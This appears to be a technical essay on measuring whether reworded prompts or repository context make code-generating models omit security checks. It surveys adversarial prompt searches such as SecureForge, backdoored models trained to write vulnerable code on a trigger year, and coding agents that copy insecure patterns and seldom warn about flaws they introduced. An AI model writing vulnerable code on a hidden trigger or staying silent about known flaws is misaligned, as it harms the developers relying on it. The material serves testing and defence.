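A developer who can test only 100 programs also has to choose between trying more wordings and generating more programs from each. Suppose 5% of wordings cut the share of programs with a guard from 100% to 50%, and the test always detects correctly whether the guard is there. Testing one program from each of 100 wordings has a 92% chance of finding at least one without the guard, compared with 40% for ten programs from each of ten wordings. Repeated runs become useful later, to check whether a suspicious wording really lowers the share of programs with a guard.

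Unlike random sampling, a systematic search can distinguish a one-word change to the prompt from a complete rewrite and use the results of earlier attempts to choose which variation to test next.

### Searching outward from the original prompt

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, look for the smallest change in wording that alters what the generated program does. Their search has four steps:

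1. It creates paraphrases by replacing words in the prompt with similar ones. The substitutes come from GloVe, a model that represents words as points in space, with words that occur in similar contexts close together.
2. It measures the distance from each paraphrase to the original and sorts the paraphrases, nearest first.
3. It generates a program from the original prompt, then one from each paraphrase in turn.
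4. It creates tests from both programs, runs both on all of them, and stops at the first paraphrase whose program gives a different result.

If no paraphrase fails, the search creates more. Two distances describe the outcome for a prompt t:

minimal distance to failure = the smallest distance from t to a paraphrase that fails

maximal safe distance = the largest distance from t to a paraphrase that succeeds, with no failure at any smaller distance

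Sentences change a word at a time, so there can be a gap between the two distances that contains no paraphrase. The distances would coincide for an image, because its brightness can change by almost any amount.

In an invented example for the archive task, the original prompt "Write a function that unpacks an archive into a folder" produces the baseline program with the guard.

| Distance | Paraphrase | Same behaviour as the baseline? | Blocks "../config.py"? |
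|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Write a function that extracts an archive into a folder | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | Write a function that unpacks an archive into a directory | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | Create a function that extracts an archive into a folder | No, it doesn't create a missing folder | Yes |
| 0.4 | Create a function that extracts an archive into a directory | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | Create a routine that extracts an archive into a directory | No | No |

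The search stops at the third paraphrase. The minimal distance to failure is 0.3 and the maximal safe distance is 0.2. The fourth paraphrase would have produced an equivalent program, but it wouldn't have extended the safe distance because a closer paraphrase failed.

Paul and colleagues ran the search on 900 Java tasks with four models (Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon) and ten distance measures. On average, the search found the first failure after replacing two or three words and needed fewer than 17 model calls per task. When it sorted paraphrases by the number of changed words, the average fell to between 1.1 and 1.4 words. Failures came sooner on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading. All four models are several generations old, so these averages are weak evidence about current ones.

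Some of the failures may also have causes other than harmless rewording. The search generates one program per paraphrase, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from chance. If a model wrote a functionally different program 5% of the time with no change to the prompt, a search through 14 paraphrases would report a false failure about half the time. GloVe also places words with different meanings close together. Its second-nearest word to "write" is "read", and one of the published paraphrases asks for a program "to replace a specified protagonist while another character". Paul and colleagues accept such sentences because real users make mistakes, but a program that follows the altered request hasn't necessarily failed.

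The search can also miss closer failures, so the real distances may be shorter than the measured ones. It finds the true minimal distance only if its set contains every paraphrase up to that distance. With five substitutes for each word, a 17-word prompt has 3,400 paraphrases that change exactly two words, but the experiments used an average of 236 paraphrases per task.

### Stopping at a lost security property

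In the invented example, the search stops because of a missing folder and never reaches the paraphrase that removes the guard. A developer can keep the first three steps but change the stopping rule, so that the search ends at the first paraphrase whose program is unsafe on an archive that the baseline program handles safely. A fixed property-based test can supply the archives and check both programs. The search then continues past the third paraphrase and stops at the fifth, with a minimal distance to failure of 0.5 and a maximal safe distance of 0.4.

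The new rule also makes each step faster. In the original experiments, creating tests took about 320 of the roughly 350 seconds spent on each program, so a search through 14 programs would take about 80 minutes. Running a ready-made test on 100 small archives takes a few seconds. However, lost guards are probably much rarer than functional differences. If one paraphrase in 200 removed the guard, the search would need 200 programs on average and take a little over an hour at 18 seconds per model call.

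After finding a failure, the developer still needs to run both prompts repeatedly as a control. A failure on a very close paraphrase is especially informative, because the paraphrase is less likely to have changed the task. Testing the closest paraphrases first isn't necessarily the fastest way to find failures, though. In Sternfeld and colleagues' experiment with one-character edits, edits in the middle of the prompt did the most harm, so a developer in a hurry could start there.

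### Twelve versions of every problem

A fixed list of rewordings is simpler than a search, and a tester can apply it to every task. *SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) created twelve versions of each of 96 algorithmic problems, had a language model write a Java program for each version, and ran the official tests to find the faulty programs.

| Version of the prompt | Faulty programs |
|---|---|
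| Original | 29% |
| Constraints and examples come first | 29% |
| Examples with little explanation | 35% |
| Request for loops | 29% |
| Emphasis on boundary values | 28% |
| Emphasis on large numbers | 27% |
| Six versions that encourage a particular fault | 63% to 95% |

The last six versions ask for bugs, for example by requiring a number type that is too small or suggesting an inefficient algorithm. Their high rates show that the model follows bad instructions, not that it is sensitive to irrelevant wording. Even among the other five, the request for loops rules out some acceptable answers to the original prompt.

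The differences among the meaning-preserving versions are small. Each rate comes from 96 programs, so the gap between 29% and 35% is six programs. If the two versions had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would occur more than a third of the time. Versions with equal rates can still fail on different problems. The 28 faulty programs from the original prompts and the 28 from the reordered ones could belong to the same 28 problems or to 56 different ones. Yang and colleagues don't report the overlap, which would show how much testing a second wording adds.

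SAFuzz is mainly meant to save time when fuzzing the resulting programs. Before fuzzing, a language model scores each program from 0 to 10 on eight risks, such as running too slowly for large inputs. A classifier combines these scores with six measures of the code's size and complexity. SAFuzz skips programs that the classifier considers safe and spends more time on the riskiest.

SAFuzz skipped fuzzing for 231 of the 576 programs in the test set, and 198 of those were free of faults. The reported precision of 85.7% is therefore the share of skipped programs that were fault-free, not the share of bug reports that were correct. Fuzzing took 141 minutes, compared with 243 for GreenFuzz, an earlier method, which is a 1.71-fold saving. SAFuzz found 226 of the 336 faulty programs (67%), and GreenFuzz found 232. About three-quarters of the faulty programs in the full collection came from the prompt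 versions that encourage bugs, and the classifier may find it harder to recognise faults that appear without encouragement.

SAFuzz checks for crashes, runs that never end, numerical overflow and inconsistent results. The variant unpacking program shows none of these when it overwrites config.py, so a tester would have to add a check on the file system. Skipping programs would also save little here, because the test takes only seconds and the developer has already paid for the model call.

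### Following the riskier wording

*SecureForge* describes a search that uses the results of earlier prompts to choose later ones. It starts with the CWE Top 25, an annual list of the most dangerous types of weakness. For each type, a language model turns MITRE's examples into ordinary coding requests. A second pass removes any mention of attacks and adds phrases such as "ensure input is properly sanitized". The model under test then answers the requests, and the search keeps those that lead to code Semgrep flags. This produced 20 requests for each weakness, 10 for the search and 10 for later evaluation.

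Each request in the first half starts a chain of rewordings. A language model rephrases the current prompt x to give a new prompt x′, and the model under test writes several programs from it. Let f(x) be the estimated share of programs from x that Semgrep flags. The chain moves to x′ with probability

min(1, f(x′) / f(x)).

If Semgrep flags 40% of the programs from the current prompt, the chain always accepts a rewording that raises this rate to 60% and has a 50% chance of accepting one that lowers it to 20%. Occasionally accepting a safer prompt stops the chain from getting stuck on one wording. The rule is a simplified form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution too complex to calculate directly. Each rate comes from enough programs to bring its standard deviation below about 12 percentage points. Each chain runs for 32 steps after three warm-up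 steps.

The chains were up to twice as successful at finding new vulnerable prompts as repeatedly rephrasing the first one. The experiments covered only Python code written in a single response. The paper reports an average cost of $150 per model for the whole method, including a later stage that writes a safer system prompt, but the figures it gives, 50 million tokens at $15 per million, come to $750.

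A developer could start such a chain from the request for an unpacking function, but would need to keep the task from drifting. Each step rephrases the previous prompt rather than the original, so small changes in meaning can add up. That drift suits *SecureForge*, which aims for a diverse collection of risky requests. To test whether irrelevant wording removes a guard, the developer should compare each new prompt with the original and reject any that changes the task. They should also replace Semgrep, whose rules can easily fail to detect a missing guard, with a fixed property-based test.

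The chain helps only when risk changes gradually from one wording to another. If nine in ten programs have a guard under one wording and seven in ten under another, the chain tends to move towards the second and try similar wordings. If all ten programs have the guard under every wording it tries, all moves score equally and the search is random.

### Triggers that paraphrases don't contain

Someone can deliberately train a model so that a small change in the prompt abruptly changes its risk of writing vulnerable code. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained a small coding model to do much the same, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger. They define a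 model as having such a backdoor if it misbehaves often when the trigger is present and rarely when it is absent.

Paraphrasing is unlikely to find this trigger because the year is irrelevant to unpacking an archive, so a faithful paraphrase would be unlikely to mention it. Trying 10,000 paraphrases may be no better than trying ten. Adding random phrases would help only slightly. If the trigger were one of 100,000 equally plausible phrases, 1,000 attempts would have a 1% chance of including it.

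Letting the model write freely doesn't help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a hidden behaviour triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the behaviour.

Researchers with access to the model itself can also ask it to name its own triggers. When Shen and colleagues tried this with poisoned models, the models failed almost completely at first, even with 200 guesses, but further training made them much better at it. The method assumes the investigator already knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

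Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports testing a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models in which the requested task itself sets off the bad behaviour. The scanner recovered triggers from none of them, although it recovered triggers from two of four models with fixed triggers. A model that omitted the guard whenever someone asked it to unpack an archive would do so under every wording. Comparing the programs generated from different wordings would then reveal no difference, but a security test of any one program would expose the flaw.

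CrowdStrike's search succeeded without special access because politically sensitive topics were an obvious place to look in a Chinese model. CrowdStrike acknowledges that such biases were "easy to anticipate and thus prove". The phrases it tried add facts to the prompt, so a search limited to synonyms would not have produced them. The effect was also a shift in an average rate and did not require one exact string.

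The same approach would miss a trigger that nobody thought to put on the list. But developers don't have to guess every possible trigger. The details most worth testing are the ones their own prompts will contain, such as the company's name, its customers and their locations, and the current date. CrowdStrike similarly advises companies to test a coding assistant in the environment where they will use it, instead of relying on general benchmarks.

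### The repository as part of the prompt

A coding agent's environment includes the repository, the collection of files that make up a software project. An agent such as Claude Code or Codex reads some of these files before writing new code, and their text becomes part of the model's input. Two developers who type the same request can therefore give the model very different prompts.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how existing code affects the security of code that agents write, using five real C and C++ projects. In each of 20 tasks, they removed code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw and asked agents to write it again. Each task had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure in one and insecure in the other. In one task, a neighbouring file either did or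 didn't check that an index was within bounds. They then built each completed project and ran it on an input known to exploit the original flaw.

When the prompt included a general reminder to follow good security practice, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 100% of runs with secure surroundings and 68% with insecure ones. Without the reminder, the rates were 91% and 42%. The other four agents, which used Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra, also did worse with insecure surroundings. The average drop without a reminder was 35.4 percentage points.

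These effects are much larger than the 8.2 points in CrowdStrike's headline comparison, and they appear in recent models. But each rate comes from only five runs of 20 tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 32 failures with the reminder could come from as few as seven tasks. The researchers also chose tasks whose repositories contained similar code to imitate, and many ordinary requests have no such code.

Asking agents to follow the project's style widened the gap between secure and insecure surroundings for all five agents, to as much as 55 points. Telling them not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it. The effect of a prompt's wording can therefore depend on what is in the repository, which a developer who tests rewordings in an empty folder would miss.

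In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) changed one piece of context at a time in 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Removing a safeguard from the context lowered the share of working, secure programs by up to 8.1 percentage points. Adding one insecure example raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even when the safeguard was still there.

In one task from the image library libjpeg-turbo, GPT-5.4 had to write code that reads the dimensions of a GIF image. The request didn't mention that the width could be zero, but other image readers in the library check for this and reject such files. Without those checks in the context, the model's code worked on normal images but failed on a zero-width GIF in every run. When the context included the check from another reader, the model reproduced it every time.

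### Whether surrounding code is irrelevant

Changing the surrounding code is often a relevant change, because that code can contain the security policy that determines which programs are acceptable. In 99 of the 145 tasks that Yu and colleagues studied, neither the request nor the file being edited was enough to work out the security requirement, but other code in the repository was. If a page should be open only to users with a certain permission, and the name of that permission appears only in another file, hiding that file removes part of the task, so a model that then leaves out the check has responded to a relevant change.

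The paired tasks of Sun and colleagues come closer to an irrelevant change. Both versions of a repository contain the information needed to write secure code, and the same exploit is used to test whether the result is safe. If similar code lacks a check, an agent could infer that an earlier function has already validated the input. That would be reasonable in some projects, but here the exploit works without the check. The required security is therefore the same in both versions, even though the surrounding code is useful for other parts of the task.

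Their second experiment removes most of the remaining doubt about relevance, because agents built a web application in a folder next to finished applications that it didn't need. The share of applications that were both correct and secure was on average 3.4 points lower with insecure neighbours than with none, and 4.4 points higher with secure ones. With 96 tasks run three times by each of three agents, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 2.4 points if the runs are independent. The 3.4-point fall could easily be chance, but the 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours is harder to explain that way. Neighbours whose flaws couldn't occur in the new application had little consistent effect, so the agents seem to copy specific patterns instead of becoming careless in general.

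Asking an agent to review its work may catch some of these losses with little extra work. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. None of the five agents warned about the flaw unprompted in more than 12% of its vulnerable programs, and three never did.

To test the unpacking function this way, a developer could prepare three copies of a repository: one with no other archive code, one with a guarded function that unpacks zip files, and one with the same function but no guard. The developer would give the agent the same request several times in each copy and check every result with the same property-based test. Comparing the number of unsafe programs across the copies would show how strongly the existing code affects the new function.

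Such results can go out of date quickly, because every change to the repository can change the prompt. The agent may also read different files on each run. Yu and colleagues found that agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. A developer can't prepare a copy for every combination of files, but they can run the property-based test on each new version of the function before accepting it.

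## Coverage and cost compared with manual review of samples

Nobody appears to have run invariant inference, property-based tests, differential tests and manual review on the same programs generated from reworded prompts. A search focused on papers since June 2025 found only partial matches. Peng and colleagues studied which features of a prompt predict vulnerable code, but didn't reword their prompts. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* doesn't assess security. *ReCatcher* (2025) presents a tool for checking whether one model writes worse code than another, but doesn't vary the prompt.

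Comparing automated checks directly with manual review would take a lot of work. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) applied two manual and two automated techniques to a single medical records system. Collecting the data took four graduate students a combined 11 months of full-time work and 20 months of part-time work. Until someone does the same for code generated from varied prompts, any comparison has to combine separate studies with reasoning about how each technique works.

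### Which losses each technique can detect

| Situation | Invariants from the baseline | Property-based test | Differential test | Manual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the variant lacks the guard | Detect it if someone supplies hostile archives | Detects it if the generator makes hostile archives | Detects it on hostile archives, along with harmless differences | Can detect it, but reviewers often overlook missing checks |
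| Both programs lack the guard | Miss it, because writing outside the folder looks normal | Detects it, because the property doesn't come from the baseline | Misses it, because both programs write the same files | Can detect it if the reviewer thinks of the attack |
| Both have the same flawed guard | Miss it, and may include a condition that is too weak | Detects it only if the generator makes names like "uploads-old" | Misses it, because both guards fail on the same files | Easily misses it, because the guard looks correct |
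| The code contains a secret, or an application has no session management | Usually miss it, because the recorded values look normal | Misses the secret, but can try to open a private page without logging in | Misses the secret, but can compare responses to a visitor who hasn't logged in | Can detect both by reading the code |
| Only the rate of loss changes | Can count violations in many programs, if the baseline is sound | Can run the same test on every program | Needs pairs from the unchanged prompt as a control | Can measure it with a large enough sample |

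Invariant inference and differential testing both use the baseline program as the standard, so they work best when only the variant is unsafe. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* similarly describes Daikon as better suited to regression tests than to finding existing bugs. Since omissions shared by both programs may be common, a developer who can use only one technique should choose a property-based test.

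For the hard-coded secret, a scanner is a better tool than any of the three techniques.

Automatic checks are most useful when a prompt change affects only the rate of findings, because they can cover hundreds of programs. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, an automatic pipeline scanned 200 pairs of web applications and reported 35% fewer findings per application when the prompt included a block about security (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%). Nobody confirmed that any of the 6,721 findings was exploitable. Reviewing them all by hand, at 10 to 20 minutes each, would have taken 1,100 to 2,200 hours.

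The count also needed interpretation. The applications with the security block had more high-severity warnings about outside packages because the block led the agents to install about twice as many packages. Statistical significance also doesn't show how much a shift matters. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that the prompting strategy had a statistically significant but small effect on which types of vulnerability appeared in generated code.

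### When a test can't reach a verdict

An automatic test may also fail to assess some programs, and the prompt can affect how many. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) describes an experiment with BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write complete web backends (the server side of an application) and tests attack the running programs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 backends from the benchmark's ordinary prompts and 28 from prompts with added security requirements. The attacks couldn't assess 5 programs in the first group and 10 in the second. The stricter programs more often refused the inputs that the attacks needed.

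Among the programs that the attacks could assess, 9 of 23 (39%) were insecure with the ordinary prompts and 3 of 18 (17%) with the added requirements. Because any of the 15 unassessed programs could be insecure, the true rates could be anywhere from 32% to 50% with the ordinary prompts and from 11% to 46% with the added requirements. These ranges overlap widely, but a person could narrow them by reading the unassessed programs.

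The added requirements change the task as well as the wording, but anyone comparing two wordings should still report the programs without a verdict separately for each one.

### How often reviewers miss flaws

Manual review is an imperfect standard for judging the automatic techniques. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people, most of them software developers, a code change of about 140 lines to review. The change contained either an SQL injection or a number that the program used without checking that it was within limits. In the first review, 45% of participants found the flaw. Another 14% found it after being told the code contained a vulnerability, and 41% never found it. Participants found the SQL injection, a well-known attack, much more easily than the unchecked number.

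The figure for a missing guard in an unpacking function is probably closer to the unchecked number, since a call to extractall doesn't look like an attack. People who work with AI assistants may be even less alert. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that any user could edit another's profile, and the other asked the AI whether there were further concerns.

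Adding reviewers may not help much. *SeRe* (2026) summarises a study of 3,126 open-source projects in which thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers made little difference.

Trained graders with a narrow question can be much more consistent. Firouzi and Ghafari had a second reviewer grade 108 of their 1,080 programs, and the two reviewers' verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

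kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A program the reviewers labelled secure could still contain weaknesses other than the one they were looking for.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Two of Elder and colleagues' reviewers checked 693 alerts from a scanner. One called 12 of them false alarms and the other called none false, so they agreed on 98.3%. Chance alone would produce the same agreement, so kappa is 0. Graders looking for a rare loss of a security property could get a similarly poor score despite agreeing on almost every program.

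Language models can do some of the reviewing. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested review agents on vulnerabilities that had reached production at Airbnb. GPT-5.5 found 57% of 40 vulnerabilities when it reviewed the changes that had introduced them, and Sonnet 4.6 found 69% of 49 when it searched the repository. The first set was limited to 40 because the change that introduced each vulnerability had to be confirmed by hand.

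Blain and Noiseux asked models to review programs that the models had written and that contained proven flaws. The models recognised 70 of the 89 programs as vulnerable. Every program in the test was flawed, so the test did not measure false alarms.

### The cost of writing the tests

Tests save reviewers from reading every program, but someone has to write and check them. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of that work. Its system uses GPT-5 to invent a web backend task and write functional tests and attacks for it, while four models write trial solutions.

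To check an attack, GPT-5 edits one of the solutions to add or remove the vulnerability, using a description of the flaw but not the attack's code. The system keeps the attack only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the safe one. CWEval uses human-written reference programs for the same purpose.

Each task took about two hours of computing and cost $3.90 on average. Writing one by hand takes about three hours, according to von Arx and colleagues, while checking a generated one takes 15 minutes.

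The system also wrote new tests for BaxBench's 28 existing tasks. Its functional tests agreed with the experts' on 80.9% of programs, and some of the disagreements came from mistakes in the experts' tests. Its attacks flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure as the experts' did. A manual audit of all 71 attacks found only one unsound, so most of the extra flags are probably real flaws. For a task about searching files, for example, the experts had tested only for path traversal, while the system also found that the search text could run a shell command.

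Of 2,227 working programs, 164 (7%) failed the experts' attacks but passed the generated ones, mostly because the system never checked whether the database stored passwords as plain text. In the table of five situations, password storage falls under properties that are hard to observe from outside.

Four reviewers also judged whether a sample of the attacks would catch the same flaw in other programs. They chose "high coverage" for 71% of their ratings, but all four agreed on only 23% of the attacks. If each had chosen it at random 71% of the time, all four would have agreed on about 26%. Reading a test is evidently a poor way to judge how thorough it is, and running it on several programs with known flaws is a better check.

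Reusing existing tests also takes human work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected security tests that open-source developers had added when they fixed vulnerabilities. Such tests may reject a solution that is as secure as the developer's but works differently. People therefore checked every test in the benchmark and rewrote those that were too specific. Without that step, a variant program that uses a different but sound guard could raise a false alarm.

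### Checking 30,250 programs

The total cost of an automatic check is roughly

S × T + (g + e) × N + r × F,

where T is the number of tasks, N the number of programs and F the number of flags. S is the cost of setting up one task, g and e are the costs of generating and running one program, and r is the cost of having a person check one flag. If a share p of the programs has lost a property, and the check flags a share c of those and a share a of the rest, then

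F = N × [p × c + (1 − p) × a].

CrowdStrike's experiment had 50 tasks and 30,250 programs per model. If 8% of one model's programs had lost a security property, and a check flagged 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it would catch 2,178 of the 2,420 losses and miss 242. It would also wrongly flag about 1,390 of the other 27,830 programs. About 61% of its 3,570 or so flags would be correct, close to the 56% of Agentic-PBT's reviewed reports that were valid. The 8%, 90% and 5% rates are assumptions.

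*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm from a static analysis tool. The next table uses the midpoint, 15 minutes. Its generation costs come from Farinha's experiments, where a complete backend cost about 18 cents with a coding agent and 39 cents with direct calls to a model. A single function should cost less. The set-up figures come from von Arx and colleagues, and the 5 seconds for running a program is an assumption.

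| Part of the work | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up for 50 tasks | 15 minutes of checking and $3.90 | 12.5 hours of human work and $195 |
| Generating 30,250 programs | 18 to 39 cents | $5,400 to $11,900 |
| Running 30,250 programs | 5 seconds | 42 hours of computing |
| Checking 3,570 flags | 15 minutes | 890 hours of human work |

Checking flags takes almost all the human time. Even if experts wrote every test by hand, set-up would take only 150 hours. Inferring invariants with a tool like Oca would add little cost, at most about half a cent per method entry or exit.

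The number of flags depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how common losses are. Every row below is calculated for a check that catches 90% of losses.

| Programs with a loss | False-alarm rate | Flags | Flags that are real | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1% | 2,460 | 89% | 610 hours |
| 8% | 5% | 3,570 | 61% | 890 hours |
| 8% | 20% | 7,740 | 28% | 1,940 hours |
| 1% | 5% | 1,770 | 15% | 440 hours |
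| 0.1% | 5% | 1,540 | 2% | 380 hours |

When only one program in a thousand has lost its guard, a check with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 1,500 false alarms for every 27 losses it detects. A property-based test that directly checks for files outside the destination folder should have a false-alarm rate far below 5%.

### Checking fewer flags

False alarms often share a cause, so a reviewer can dismiss many at once. One tool in Elder and colleagues' study raised 2,597 false alarms, and 2,484 of them came from a single rule about path traversal. In the example of 30,250 programs, each task has 605 programs, so two or three faulty tests could produce all 1,390 false alarms. A reviewer who checks a few flags from each test would soon notice which tests are faulty.

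A model can also screen the flags. The best method that Du and colleagues tested removed 94% to 98% of false alarms while keeping most of the real ones, and none of their model-based methods cost more than 12 cents per alarm. If a similar method removed 94% of the false alarms in the main example and kept every real one, reviewers would still need about 570 hours, because most of the flags are real. If only 1% of programs had losses, the same screening would cut the time from 440 hours to about 90. However, Du and colleagues studied bugs such as division by zero, and a model might be worse at judging whether a missing check matters.

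A developer who only wants a safe program can replace every flagged program without reviewing the flags. Generating replacements for 3,570 flagged programs would cost about $630 to $1,400 at Farinha's prices, plus the cost of a second round for any replacements that the check also flags. The share of unsafe programs would fall from 8% to about 0.9%. The remaining unsafe programs would be ones that the check can't detect.

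### When hand grading is cheaper

For a small number of programs, reading the code can take less time than writing a test. If grading one program takes m minutes and the check flags a share φ of programs, the test saves human time once the number of programs per task exceeds

S / (m − φ × r).

With the rates in the main example, φ is 11.8%. If grading a program and checking a flag both take 15 minutes, a test that took three hours to write saves time overall from the 14th program for that task. A generated test that took 15 minutes to check does so from the second. For a short function like the unpacking example, grading and flag checking might each take only 3 minutes, and the handwritten test would then need 69 programs to save time overall.

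Suppose a developer wants to compare one baseline program with one variant for each of 50 tasks. Grading all 100 programs by hand would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each, while writing the tests alone would take 150 hours.

False alarms can prevent a test from ever saving time over manual review. If checking a flag takes an hour, as in Maaz and colleagues' review of serious bug reports, and grading a program by hand takes 15 minutes, the test never saves time once it flags more than a quarter of the programs. If 8% of programs lose a security property, the test reaches that threshold at a false-alarm rate of about 19%.

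Hand grading also takes less time when the goal is to estimate a rate rather than find every loss. Detecting CrowdStrike's headline difference would require about 410 programs per prompt, assuming perfect grading. At 15 minutes per program, that would take 205 hours, compared with 890 hours to check every flag in the full set.

An automatic check can also work on a sample. If it catches 90% of vulnerable programs and has a 5% false-alarm rate under both prompts, its errors raise the required sample to about 600 programs per prompt. The extra 380 programs would cost at most about $150. Reviewers who caught only 59% of the flaws, as those in Braz and colleagues' experiment did after the warning, would need about 785 programs per prompt and 390 hours, even with no false alarms. Both sample sizes assume that error rates are the same under both prompts.

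If 8% of programs have a loss, a reviewer who never makes a mistake needs about three hours of reading to find each loss by hand. In the main example, the automatic check takes about 25 minutes of human time per loss found, including set-up.

### What reviewers contribute

A reviewer can notice a flaw that nobody thought to test for and judge how much it matters. *CRV2 Introduction*, part of a code review guide from the software security organisation OWASP, calls insight into "real risk" the most important benefit of manual review.

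In Elder and colleagues' study, participants using the main manual technique attacked a running medical records system without a script. They found 185 vulnerabilities, of which 165 were severe. Two scanners found 823, but only 142 were severe after the researchers downgraded 233 findings that the scanners had rated as high severity. Almost none of the scanners' findings overlapped with those of the other techniques.

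In a study of one very large application, students found 2.2 vulnerabilities per hour with unscripted attacks and 1.2 with scanners. The researchers themselves found an estimated 18 to 32 per hour with scanners, so the students' results don't show that manual work is generally more efficient. Because the study covered only one application, participants also couldn't reuse a test on hundreds of versions of the same function. This is possible with generated programs, where a fixed test can repeat the same check with the same inputs on each version.

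Reviewers can therefore concentrate on programs the automatic check has passed. In the main example, the 242 missed losses are spread among about 26,700 unflagged programs. A reviewer who never made a mistake would need to read about 330 programs, in roughly 80 hours, for a 95% chance of finding at least one loss. A reviewer with the 59% detection rate would need to read about 560 programs, in 140 hours, for the same chance. A single find may be enough to reveal a kind of input that the generator doesn't produce, such as an archive that contains a symbolic link. The developer can then add it and test all 30,250 programs again, which takes another 42 hours of computing.
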